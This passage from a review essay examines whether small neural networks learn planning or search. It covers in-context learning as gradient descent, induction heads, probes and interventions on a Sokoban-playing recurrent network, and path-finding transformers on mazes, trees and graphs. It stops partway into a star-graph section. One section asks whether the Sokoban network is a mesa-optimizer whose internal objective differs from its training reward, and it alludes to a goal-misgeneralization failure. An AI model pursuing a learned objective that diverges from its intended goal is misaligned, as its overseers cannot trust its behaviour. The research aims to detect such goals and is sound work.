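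Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. They couldn't try every subset of parameters, and it isn't clear that any subset would have been the right target. In von Oswald and colleagues' follow-up account, the inner model's parameters are in the activations, not the transformer's learned weights, so fine-tuning a value matrix is only a rough stand-in for updating that inner model. The experiment is more informative about Dai and colleagues' bolder 2023 claim that in-context learning works like fine-tuning the language model itself.

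Deutch and colleagues re-examined the evidence for this bolder claim on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They measured whether examples in the prompt shift each attention layer's outputs in the same direction as fine-tuning does, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Averaged over the five datasets for which they report both scores, the pretrained model scored 0.086 and an untrained network with random weights scored 0.088. The untrained network cannot learn in context, so its score can't come from a learned optimizer. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention, the pretrained model did better on three of the five datasets and about equally on the other two.

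Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to doubt the bolder claim. Gradient descent updates a layer using error signals from all the layers above it, but in a forward pass a layer receives information only from below. A modified procedure that respects this limit raised the average similarity of the layer outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 over six datasets, which is still low. None of this refutes the original proposal about a small inner regression, which they explicitly say is a different claim.

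### Newer theory

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) later generalized the idea in *Learning without training*. They prove that a transformer block reading a prompt gives exactly the same output as it would without the prompt but with slightly different weights. As the prompt gets longer, these implied weights change step by step, and each step can be written as gradient descent on some loss.

But one can write any sequence of weight changes as gradient steps. If a weight moves from 3 to 5, that is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss *−2w*. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their result holds for every prompt and even for untrained weights, so it can't distinguish a model that has learned to optimize from one that hasn't. They do recover a true regression step for linear attention with specially chosen weights, and call it an existence proof.

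Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that if the training sequences come from many different sources, a model that predicts well has to work out from the context which source it is reading, so its predictions improve as the context grows. On this view, a language model should learn in context whether it uses gradient descent or some other algorithm. Their experiments use synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) still presents the gradient-descent account among the theoretical perspectives on in-context learning, citing transformers trained on regression tasks.

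### Induction heads

Another finding from small transformers carried over better. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Dalloway" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, this takes two layers. The first copies information about "Mrs" into the position of "Dalloway", and the second uses that information to find the position when "Mrs" appears again. Researchers first found induction heads in two-layer models made only of attention layers, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) then looked for them in large models. The weights of large models were much harder to analyse, so the researchers identified the heads by their copying and gathered evidence that these heads play a major role in in-context learning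 generally. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), manipulating the heads changed how well models learned in context, but the full theory covers only models with two attention layers and needs further tests.

The transformers in that work had learned from natural text, so the step to larger models did not also change the kind of data or the training objective. Copying is also easy to test for in any model, whereas researchers testing for gradient descent have to guess the inner model and its loss. The claim that carried over was also smaller, since it concerned one component and relied on its behaviour more than on its exact circuit. Counting the two cases as one failure and one success would be a poor way to estimate how many toy findings transfer, because they are well known for having attracted attention, which makes them a poor sample, and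 they had to meet different standards. They also aren't independent, because the first step of an induction head is the same merging of neighbouring tokens that von Oswald and colleagues found in their number-sequence models and again in the small models they trained on text.

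## A recurrent network that plans in Sokoban

The work on in-context learning could not show whether small networks learn to compare several candidates. Researchers have examined that question in unusual detail in a network that plays Sokoban. They agree that the network forms plans and acts on them, but disagree about whether it searches.

### A game with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it out. A box against a long straight wall can only slide along it, so the level is lost if no free target lies beside that wall.

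Other fatal pushes are harder to spot. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the network pushed one box aside, then cut off a third box while moving a second to its target. When it moved the second box first, all three had room. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for solving Sokoban levels of every size, and they don't expect one to exist.

The standard 10×10 levels come in three grades. Guez and colleagues generated the "unfiltered" levels at random. They made the medium grade from levels that one trained network failed to solve in ten attempts, and the hard grade from levels that a better network could not solve.

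### A network with memory but no planner

The network is called DRC(3,3), short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Its layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every square of the board, combining the numbers at that square with those at its eight neighbours. Each layer's state includes 32 grids of numbers, called channels, which have the same layout as the board, so each number belongs to a particular square. The layers also have memory, with learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add.

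Three such layers run in sequence, and the sequence runs three times before each move, with each run called a tick. At each tick, every layer receives the board, and the bottom layer also receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. After the third tick, a small conventional network turns the grids into a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward.

Guez and colleagues trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning. It received rewards, but no rules of the game and no simulator in which to try out moves. Suppose the network gives move *a<sub>t</sub>* the probability *π(a<sub>t</sub>)* and estimates the future reward as *v<sub>t</sub>*, and the reward that follows is *g<sub>t</sub>*. In simplified form, training then shifts the parameters *θ* in the direction

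$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

Training makes a move more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. This rule does not require the network to plan. Designers of earlier agents had built in a tree of future states or a learned simulator, and Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a general-purpose network could do without either.

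### Behaviour that looks like planning

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and benefit from extra time to think. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. A much larger convolutional network without memory solved 96%, and an agent with a built-in simulator solved 84%. DRC(3,3) trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

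To test the effect of thinking time, researchers made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept running on the same picture. This raised its success on medium levels by about 5%. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the gain as 4.7% when the network sees the first observation ten times. Taufeeque and colleagues had reported the same gain in 2024, but for six extra steps, with a slight decline beyond sixteen.

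The extra time seems to prevent hasty pushes. On levels that the agent solved only when given six thinking steps, it brought the first box to a target about four steps too early without them. The agent also learned to make time by walking in circles without touching a box, which it does in many levels even though every step reduces its reward. The 2024 team recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them beginning within the first five steps. Forcing the agent to wait six steps before moving removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the team retrained the network with an explicit "wait" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving, waiting replaced much of the circling.

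This is good evidence that the network uses the time, but it doesn't show that it compares plans. A convolution passes detailed information only one square at a time, so almost any rule that depends on distant parts of the board would work better after more ticks. Telling these explanations apart requires looking inside the network.

### Reading future moves from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and fitted linear probes to it. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers stored at that square in one layer, so with five possible outputs it had 160 parameters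 and little capacity to compute the route itself.

The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be highly accurate. The researchers therefore used F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and missed cases, and averaged them over the five answers. The probes did far better than baseline probes given the raw board instead of the network's activations. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input improved the baseline probes considerably but the network probes only a little, which suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square.

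Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes for hard levels, combining all three layers. Their box probe reached an F1 score of 86.4% and predicted at least 90% of box pushes fifty steps ahead. The probe for the agent's own steps reached an F1 score of 72.3%. This difference fits Bush and colleagues' suspicion that the network first plans routes for the boxes and then adds the walking needed to push them.

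The decoded plans improve with time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the probes predicted its later behaviour increasingly well over the fifteen additional ticks. They also saved copies of the network throughout early training, and the copies with more readable plans tended to solve more additional levels when given time to think. That correlation links the plans to the benefit from extra thinking time, though both could simply improve as the network gets better at the game.

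### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these representations, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent took the short route. The researchers then altered the activations *g* at selected squares by adding the vector *w* that a probe had learned for a particular answer:

$$g' = g + w$$

They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested this on 200 levels where the routes were for the agent and 200 where they were for a box. As a baseline, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

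| Layer altered | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, and their success on the agent's path varied widely between vectors. The third-layer results for boxes are the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there. The "never" vector might partly encode an obstacle, since the agent never steps on a wall either. If so, the researchers would have changed the maze as the network represents it, as well as the plan.

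The 2024 experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues are less open to this doubt, because they changed one direction of movement to another. They also used hard levels instead of hand-made ones, where they found that simply adding a vector was not precise enough. If *h* stands for the activations and *p* for the probe's vector, they made the smallest change that brings the probe's score up to a chosen value *α*:

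$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

Changing a box's direction in this way changed the agent's action to match in 49.3% of cases on average. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have trapped a box. The success rate was 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap. When they changed the agent's own direction instead, the two rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

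When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually replaced it with a better one. So the network keeps revising its route as it plays, rather than just following a stored one.

### Two verdicts on the same kind of network

Bush and colleagues think this revision is a search. In their decoded plans, routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, which they say resembles a parallel bidirectional search. In one level, the network first plans to push a box down into a corridor and then sideways to a nearby target. The route is short, but the box would block the corridor, so the agent could neither get behind it for the sideways push nor reach another box. Over the next few ticks, the decoded plan changes to a longer route that works. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the network evaluating and rejecting a plan.

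This evidence consists of selected examples on hand-made levels, and it doesn't establish that the decoded plan changed because the network evaluated it and found the corridor blocked. A heuristic that needs several ticks to process the whole corridor would produce the same sequence of pictures.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues asked separately whether the network has a plan and whether it searches. Their definition of search is close to the one used here, but it requires selecting the plan with the highest predicted value. They found strong evidence for a plan that drives behaviour, but very limited evidence for search. In one level, the box probe first predicted one route and later another, but the researchers found neither two plans represented at once nor a mechanism for choosing between them.

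The researchers also looked for the value the network assigned to each plan. A probe of the whole board could predict the network's estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares the agent would step on. Probes of single squares did worse, and the researchers found no sign that these picked up the values of competing plans.

They also compared the network with A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores game states one by one. The number of states A\* had to explore did not predict how much thinking time the network needed. This is evidence against the network examining options one after another, but little evidence against a parallel search. A network that extends many routes at once would need time in proportion to the length of the solution, not the number of options, and the levels that benefited most from thinking time did have longer solutions.

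### How the network builds a route

In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected the network directly instead of using probes. They examined all 96 channels of its hidden state and could interpret 75. Twenty of these mark the squares from which the agent will push a box in a particular direction, with separate channels for up, down, left and right. Ten do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the path channels.

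To check their channel labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute these channels from the board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best-case result with the earlier probe. Edits to the agent's own steps worked in 53.2% of cases, up from 20.7% with the probe. The researchers conclude that the probes had mixed path channels with others that were only correlated with the plan.

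Some channels hold the plan for roughly the next ten steps and others hold the plan for later steps. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It stores the second crossing in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

A simplified example shows how a route grows. Suppose a box stands on the first square of a clear corridor and the target is on the fifth. The agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the "box right" channel is active on those four squares in the finished plan.

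At first, the weights that read the board activate the channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, next to the target. The weights that connect the channel to itself then copy this activity to neighbouring squares. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights plan-extension kernels. A forward kernel copies activity from square 1 to square 2, and a backward kernel copies it from square 4 to square 3. The two halves now form a complete route. A longer corridor would require repeating the copying step more times.

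Other kernels copy activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. They are weaker than the straight ones, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it. Walls and targets contribute negative values that keep the route from extending into them. Further channels copy the box's route to the squares where the agent must stand. They also extract the next step and pass it to the output.

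### How it drops a bad branch

The same kernels can remove a route. Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate this with a level in which a route grows backward from the target and reaches a junction, where it continues straight rather than turning because the straight kernels are stronger. It then turns at a wall and soon runs into another one. There the channel's activity becomes strongly negative, and the kernels carry this negative value back along the route towards the junction. This weakens the straight branch until the other branch becomes active and joins the route growing from the box.

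To confirm the cause, the researchers made the negative values at the final wall positive. The network no longer backtracked and instead planned a path straight through the wall. They repeated this intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. It preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

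One of those functions is to choose between routes that both work. The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so a slightly stronger one soon shuts off the rest. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both appeared at first, but only one remained within a few steps. Cutting the connections between the two directions left both routes active.

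The mechanism also explains why the network fails on large levels. In 2024, the team replaced the network's final layers so that it could handle larger boards, and found that it could solve a zig-zag level of up to 15×15 squares but no larger, however much extra time it had. According to the 2025 paper, the activity fades as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels of up to 25×25. Predicting this repair is much stronger support for the account than fitting the network's normal behaviour alone. The researchers also found path channels and plan-extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

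### Does the mechanism amount to search?

This mechanism provides much of what the team could not find in 2024. Two routes can be active at once, and a process picks one. The 2025 paper therefore describes the network as implementing bidirectional search, but it is less clear whether the process evaluates the alternatives.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activity in the path channels to a value function, which scores an action by the reward it should bring. Targets anchor positive activity, obstacles produce negative activity, and the network takes the route with the stronger activity. But the activity doesn't measure a route's length, although every step costs the agent reward. They showed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing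 three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally prefers short routes only because they connect sooner.

This doesn't rule out search. Breadth-first search also extends routes one step at a time from the start and takes the first to reach the goal, without scoring complete plans. When moving a single box among fixed walls, the network generates alternative routes, discards those that hit obstacles and selects one that connects the box to the goal. That fits the definition of learned search used here, though the network evaluates routes crudely. It doesn't clearly meet the team's 2024 definition, which requires choosing the plan with the highest predicted value.

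The case is weaker for whole levels, where the main difficulty is that boxes interfere with one another. In the corridor example from Bush and colleagues, the network had to reject the first route because the agent could no longer get behind the box. No wall blocked that route, so negative values spreading from walls don't explain the rejection. Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why a seemingly irrelevant change to the board sometimes changes its plan. The network may have another mechanism for comparing the orders in which it could push boxes, or it may rely on learned rules for avoiding traps.

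The 2025 paper also claims to settle whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist, offering this network as an example. The path channels do represent which routes lead to targets, but the preference for shorter routes exists only in how fast the routes grow. Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition therefore depends on how much of the objective has to be explicit. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the mismatch between this internal value and the training reward harmless. It differs greatly from the red-door failure because the network still pushes boxes to targets.

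### What the researchers claim about larger models

None of the four papers claims that language models use this algorithm. Guez and colleagues leave open whether model-free planning would work in environments as complex as the real world. Bush and colleagues say their findings matter because reinforcement learning has recently produced planning and reasoning in language models, but that it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues compared the agent's pacing to language models that improve by computing for longer.

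In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues are more explicit about the limits, warning that a transformer or a network trained on another game might learn a different algorithm. They consider it an open question whether modern AI agents internally optimize for a goal. They present their network as a model organism, a simple case in which researchers can study planning and learn to identify goals.

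The warning about transformers seems justified, because much of the mechanism depends on the board. A route can grow from square to square because neighbouring squares are also neighbours in the network, and the same kernel works everywhere because a push to the right has the same effect everywhere. Text has no such layout. It also has no obvious list of future actions to probe for, so plans in language models are harder to label. The mechanism also relies on repeated ticks, whereas a standard transformer has fixed depth.

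The plan representation may depend less on the architecture. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a convolutional network of fixed depth, which had no repeated ticks and no memory, so it had to compute its plan afresh at every move. A probe that read all its layers predicted box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5% on medium levels, and probes on single layers showed the plan improving through the early and middle layers. But the network solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC(3,3).

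## Small transformers that find paths in mazes, trees and graphs

Small transformers trained to find paths are closer to language models than the Sokoban agent is, because they pass a list of tokens through a fixed stack of attention layers. But their training data is nothing like ordinary text.

### A map of the maze

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to write paths through mazes. Each prompt lists the pairs of connected cells in random order, followed by the start and the target. Every cell is an arbitrary token, so the model has to learn from examples which cells are neighbours.

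The researchers focused on two models. The smaller one had 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters, and was trained only on mazes without forks. The larger one had 12 layers and 9.6 million parameters, and was trained on mazes with many forks. On new 6×6 mazes with forks, the larger model produced exactly the right path 82.4% of the time. Its paths ended at the target in 99.2% of these mazes, but only 84.0% obeyed the walls, so at least 15% reached the target by ignoring walls. It was also weaker at the first step, where foresight matters most. It got that step right in 86.7% of mazes, compared with 98.0% for a token at a random point on the path. On 7×7 mazes, which were more densely connected than its training mazes, it got only 29.3% of paths exactly right.

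To find out whether the model builds a map of the maze, the team fitted linear probes to its activations at a single position, the marker just before the path. Each probe predicted whether a particular cell had a wall on one of its four sides. The probes worked best at the second layer, where they could reconstruct whole mazes with few errors. Their average accuracy slightly overstates how well they worked, because the outer walls never change and make up 24 of the 144 predictions in a 6×6 maze. In the smaller model, the team also found an "adjacency head", an attention head that picks out the cells that can be reached from the current one in one step.

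None of this shows that the model searches, since a heuristic could use a map of the walls as easily as a search could. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, the team had proposed probing for whether a cell lies on the future path, which would have tested for a plan. The 2023 probes tested only for walls, and the team left interventions to later work. The map became readable at about the same time in training as the larger model's performance jumped. The researchers call this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the model uses the map. Some of their other models solved mazes well without any map that the probes could read.

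A follow-up, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), addresses the missing causal evidence. According to the summary in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), the follow-up used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, and found that the map affects the model's behaviour. This finding doesn't explain how the model gets from the map to a route.

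### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) worked out that missing step for a simpler problem. They trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 random trees, each with 16 nodes and at most two children per node. The prompt listed the tree's edges, then the goal and the root, and the model wrote the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. There are far too many possible trees for it to have memorised them.

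A tree with six nodes is enough to show the method. Node A is the root and has children B and C. B has children D and E, and E has one child, F. If the goal is F, the path is A, B, E, F. The model starts at A and has to choose between B and C. Going down, it would have to guess at every fork, but going up there is nothing to decide, because every node has only one parent. The model therefore works backward from the goal:

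- **Layer 1** copies the name of each parent to the position of its child, so the position of F in the edge E→F now holds both names. It also copies the goal, F, to the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.
- **Layer 2** looks for the edge that ends in F and copies its parent, E, to the last position.
- **Layer 3** looks for the edge that ends in E and copies B.
- **Layer 4** looks for the edge that ends in B and copies A. The path currently stands at A, so the next step is the node found just before it, B.

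Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "deduction heads" for the attention heads that do the climbing. These heads work like induction heads in reverse, finding what came before an earlier token instead of what came after it. Since the first layer only copies, a model with *n* layers can climb at most *n* − 1 edges this way, which is five for this model.

The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. Suppose that in a second tree, laid out differently, the goal's grandparent is also B. If layer 3 does nothing except write down the goal's grandparent, its output in one tree should work equally well in the other. The researchers made such swaps and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

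$$\frac{\text{loss after swap} - \text{loss of random guessing}}{\text{loss of intact model} - \text{loss of random guessing}}$$

A score of 1 means the swap did no harm. The scores were close to 1 for paths of up to five edges, which is strong evidence for the account. On longer paths, the account still described most of what happened in the first four layers, but not in the last two.

For those longer paths, the model runs several climbs at once, using positions whose own tokens are no longer needed, such as commas, as working memory. If only two layers were available for climbing in the six-node tree, the model would get from F only as far as B. Another climb, started from B at one of the commas, would reach A. Both chains contain B, so a later layer can join them into a full route. The model starts these extra climbs before it reads the goal, which comes after the edges in the prompt,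 so some of them may not turn out to be useful. When the researchers replaced the activations at these positions with those from another tree, the change had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect on paths of five edges, and a substantial effect on longer ones.

The last two layers also contain a heuristic that favours child nodes with children of their own. Every edge that does not start at the current node raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child. At A, the edges that count are B→D, B→E and E→F. If each is worth one point, B scores 2 and C scores 0, wherever the goal is. This is a sensible guess when the goal is too far away for the other methods, since a distant goal can't lie beyond a node that has no children. The 99.7% therefore comes from a mixture of look-ahead and this heuristic, which could not have been inferred from that figure alone.

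Climbing from the goal follows a single path, so it counts as look-ahead rather than search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) describes trees as trivial for search because two nodes never have more than one path between them. The parallel climbs produce several chains, but the model joins the ones that fit together and has no alternative routes to compare.

Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large language models use similar mechanisms, but they expect the general motifs to be informative about larger models. They also suggest that transformers may tend to solve planning problems in parallel. Their setup made the task easier than it would be in text, because each node was written with one token as a parent and another as a child. Their analysis covered only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upward, though the model was trained on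 shuffled lists.

A model that can write out its steps needs less depth. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies single-layer transformers on the same kind of task. The models write the path from the goal up to the root as a chain of thought, then write it in reverse.

### Graphs with more than one way to go

Saparov and colleagues studied path-finding in graphs with one-way edges and no loops. A vertex can have several parents, and a branch may never reach the goal. Given a graph, a start and a goal, the model has to name the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. A problem's difficulty depends on its lookahead, which is how far the model has to follow the branches before it can tell a right one from a wrong one. If the goal is five steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, the lookahead is two.

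The choice of training graphs made a large difference. Graphs generated at random usually have a lookahead of one or two, and almost never above six, so the researchers designed a "balanced" set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common. A simple version of these graphs would contain shortcuts, because the start would be the only vertex with no incoming edge and every other vertex would have exactly one. To hide this pattern, the researchers added a chain leading into the start and extra vertices with varied connections.

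They trained a six-layer transformer on 883 million examples from each set, with up to 41 vertices per graph. The model trained on random graphs did poorly at longer lookaheads, including five, which occasionally appeared in its training data. The model trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on every test set, and a third model, trained on star-shaped graphs, fell in between. When the balanced training set stopped at a lookahead of 12, the model could solve graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

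The algorithm they infer is called path merging. At the position of each vertex, the model stores a set of vertices that can be reached from it. In each layer, the model combines a vertex's set with the set of one of the farthest vertices in it. In the chain 1→2→3→4→5, vertex 1 might begin with {1, 2} and vertex 2 with {2, 3}, which combine to give {1, 2, 3}. By then vertex 3 has built up {3, 4, 5}, so one more merge gives vertex 1 the whole chain. The distance a set covers can roughly double with every layer. The right next step is then a neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal.

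To look for this algorithm, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time to see which ones mattered, then used patching to find what information each of those depended on. They then checked whether an unbroken series of merges connected the vertices on the path to the model's output. This was true for almost all examples in the trained models, but not in an untrained one. Many merges were smaller than they could have been, which the researchers think explains the failure beyond a lookahead of 14. Their method discards operations that don't fit the algorithm, so it can't rule out that the models also use heuristics, as the researchers acknowledge.

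Path merging is closer to learned search than anything the tree model does. A model that merges paths computes where several branches lead and takes one that reaches the goal. As in the Sokoban agent, the evaluation is crude, because it only separates branches that reach the goal from branches that don't.

For each maximum graph size, the researchers trained 14 models with eight layers and a fixed width, starting from different random initializations. The share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs got larger. The researchers then fixed the maximum at 31 vertices and varied the size of the model. Larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but the amount of training needed to get past the plateau and solve the task was not clearly related to model size.

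The task was easier when the models wrote out the steps of the search, and a few layers were then enough, but the models still struggled with larger graphs. Larger models learned this version from fewer examples but needed more computation overall. Replacing the edges with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" changed little, so the symbolic format was not the problem. But those models, too, were trained only on such puzzles.

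Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers larger will not give them robust search under standard training. Their results support this for small models trained from scratch, but applying it to frontier models is a large extrapolation. They concede that much larger models might behave differently, and that starting training with easier problems or using looped models might help. Eight layers of path merging could cover long routes, so a lack of depth is unlikely to explain why the models failed on larger graphs.

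### How far a given number of layers can look

Ma and Sojoudi calculate how far a transformer with ideal weights could look. In their setting, two layers are enough for the model to write out a depth-first search of a graph that may contain loops. From the current vertex, the model moves to an unvisited child or, if there is none, goes back to the vertex it came from.

Additional layers let the model check ahead before each move. In what Ma and Sojoudi call *L*-look-ahead search, the model first asks whether the goal is within *L* − 1 steps of any unvisited child. If so, it moves to the first such child in a fixed order, and otherwise it follows the ordinary rule. They prove that for every *k* of at least 3, some transformer with *k* layers does this with

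$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

| Layers (*k*) | Layers that double the reach (*k* − 3) | Steps checked beyond the child | Total look-ahead (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 32 | 33 |

In their construction, the first layer records both ends of every edge, and the second collects the vertices within one step of each vertex. Let *R<sub>r</sub>(u)* be the set of vertices within *r* steps of vertex *u*. The next layer looks up every vertex *w* in this set and adds the vertices within *r* steps of *w*:

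$$R_{2r}(u) = \bigcup_{w \in R_r(u)} R_r(w)$$

This doubles the reach because any vertex 2*r* steps away has a halfway point *r* steps away, and the model has already computed what can be reached from there. The final layer checks whether the goal is in a child's set and excludes children already visited. Three layers therefore do other work, which leaves *k* − 3 for doubling. The 1 in the formula is the step to the child.

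A network that joins whole stretches of a route can look ahead more than one step per layer. With 80 layers, the formula gives a look-ahead of about 10<sup>23</sup> steps, far more than any graph that fits in a prompt could require. So on problems of this kind, a limited number of layers is a poor reason to think a large language model cannot look far ahead.

Ma and Sojoudi built the weights by hand, so the theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. The construction also needs a network whose width grows in proportion to the number of vertices, and it must attend to both earlier and later text, whereas a standard language model attends only to earlier text. The model also may not take the shortest route, because it checks only whether a child is close enough to the goal, not which child is closest.

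### What training finds

Ma and Sojoudi prove a separate result about learning, but it covers only two layers and therefore none of the look-ahead in the table. They set the first layer by hand and train only the matrices that determine where the second layer attends. The training data are step-by-step search traces from one specially designed graph, with the vertex names shuffled. In each trace, the search visits every child of a central vertex, returning to that vertex after each one. Under these conditions, an idealised form of gradient descent finds weights that perform depth-first search on any graph with the same number of vertices. In an experiment with 16 vertices, the model improved at the predicted rates. They leave training the whole network on a wider range of graphs to future work, and note that large trained models seem to search only approximately, using heuristics.

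Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, show how far what a network learns can fall short of what it could represent. The network must identify which pairs of vertices in a graph are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with *n* layers can do this for all graphs in which connected vertices are at most 3<sup>*n*</sup> steps apart, but not for longer distances. Each added layer triples the maximum distance because a layer combines three stretches of path at a time.

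Two layers should therefore be able to handle nine steps. The team trained a standard two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 vertices, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. They then tested it on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices each, where connected vertices are at most nine steps apart. It got almost none right, and adding layers did not help.

The model had learned the heuristic that two vertices with many connections each are probably connected to one another. Ye and colleagues trace this to the mix of training graphs. When two connected vertices are too far apart for the network's depth, the proper algorithm gives the wrong answer, so such pairs push training towards the heuristic, while pairs within reach push it towards the algorithm. The team proved this for the simplified transformer. When they removed the graphs beyond the model's reach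 from the training data, both the simplified and the standard transformer learned the algorithm.

This finding is compatible with that of Saparov and colleagues, although their model needed more hard problems rather than fewer. Their random graphs were mostly too easy to require a search, whereas many of the graphs in this study were too hard for the network to solve by searching. Both models learned the algorithm once most of their training problems required it and were easy enough for them to solve.

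Pretraining text is unlikely to be balanced in this way, so path merging in a network trained on carefully chosen graphs is weak evidence that a language model has learned it too. A language model that fails on long paths may also have been trained on the wrong problems for its depth, so its failure does not show that its architecture is incapable of search.

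## One path-finding task, from a tiny transformer to GPT-5.4

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, described a path-finding problem much simpler than the graph problems above and reported that the models they trained on it failed completely. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, gave nearly the same problem to models ranging from a transformer with 1.6 million parameters to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model from March 2026. Using the same task across these models tests transfer more directly than experiments on small networks alone.

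### A graph without local clues

Both teams use star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. This one has three branches of three nodes:

```
      4 --- 9 --- 2
     /
    7 --- 1 --- 5 --- 8
     \
      3 --- 6 --- 0
```

The model receives the edges in random order, for example "5 8, 7 3, 9 2, 7 1, 6 0, 4 9, 1 5, 7 4, 3 6", along with the source, 7, and the target, 8. The right first node is 1, but nothing near the source distinguishes it from 3 and 4. All three nodes appear in two edges each, the branches are equally long, and the labels are random. Swapping 8 and 2 would change the answer to 4 but leave everything within two steps of the source the same.

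A model could follow all three branches outward and pick the one that ends at 8, which would be learned search. It could also use look-ahead, working back from 8 through 5 to 1, much as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing model did.

### Complete failure under next-token prediction

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba (which is not a transformer) to write the whole path. The models perfectly reproduced the paths for up to 200,000 training graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, they picked the first node at random, so they were right about half the time with two branches and a fifth of the time with five.

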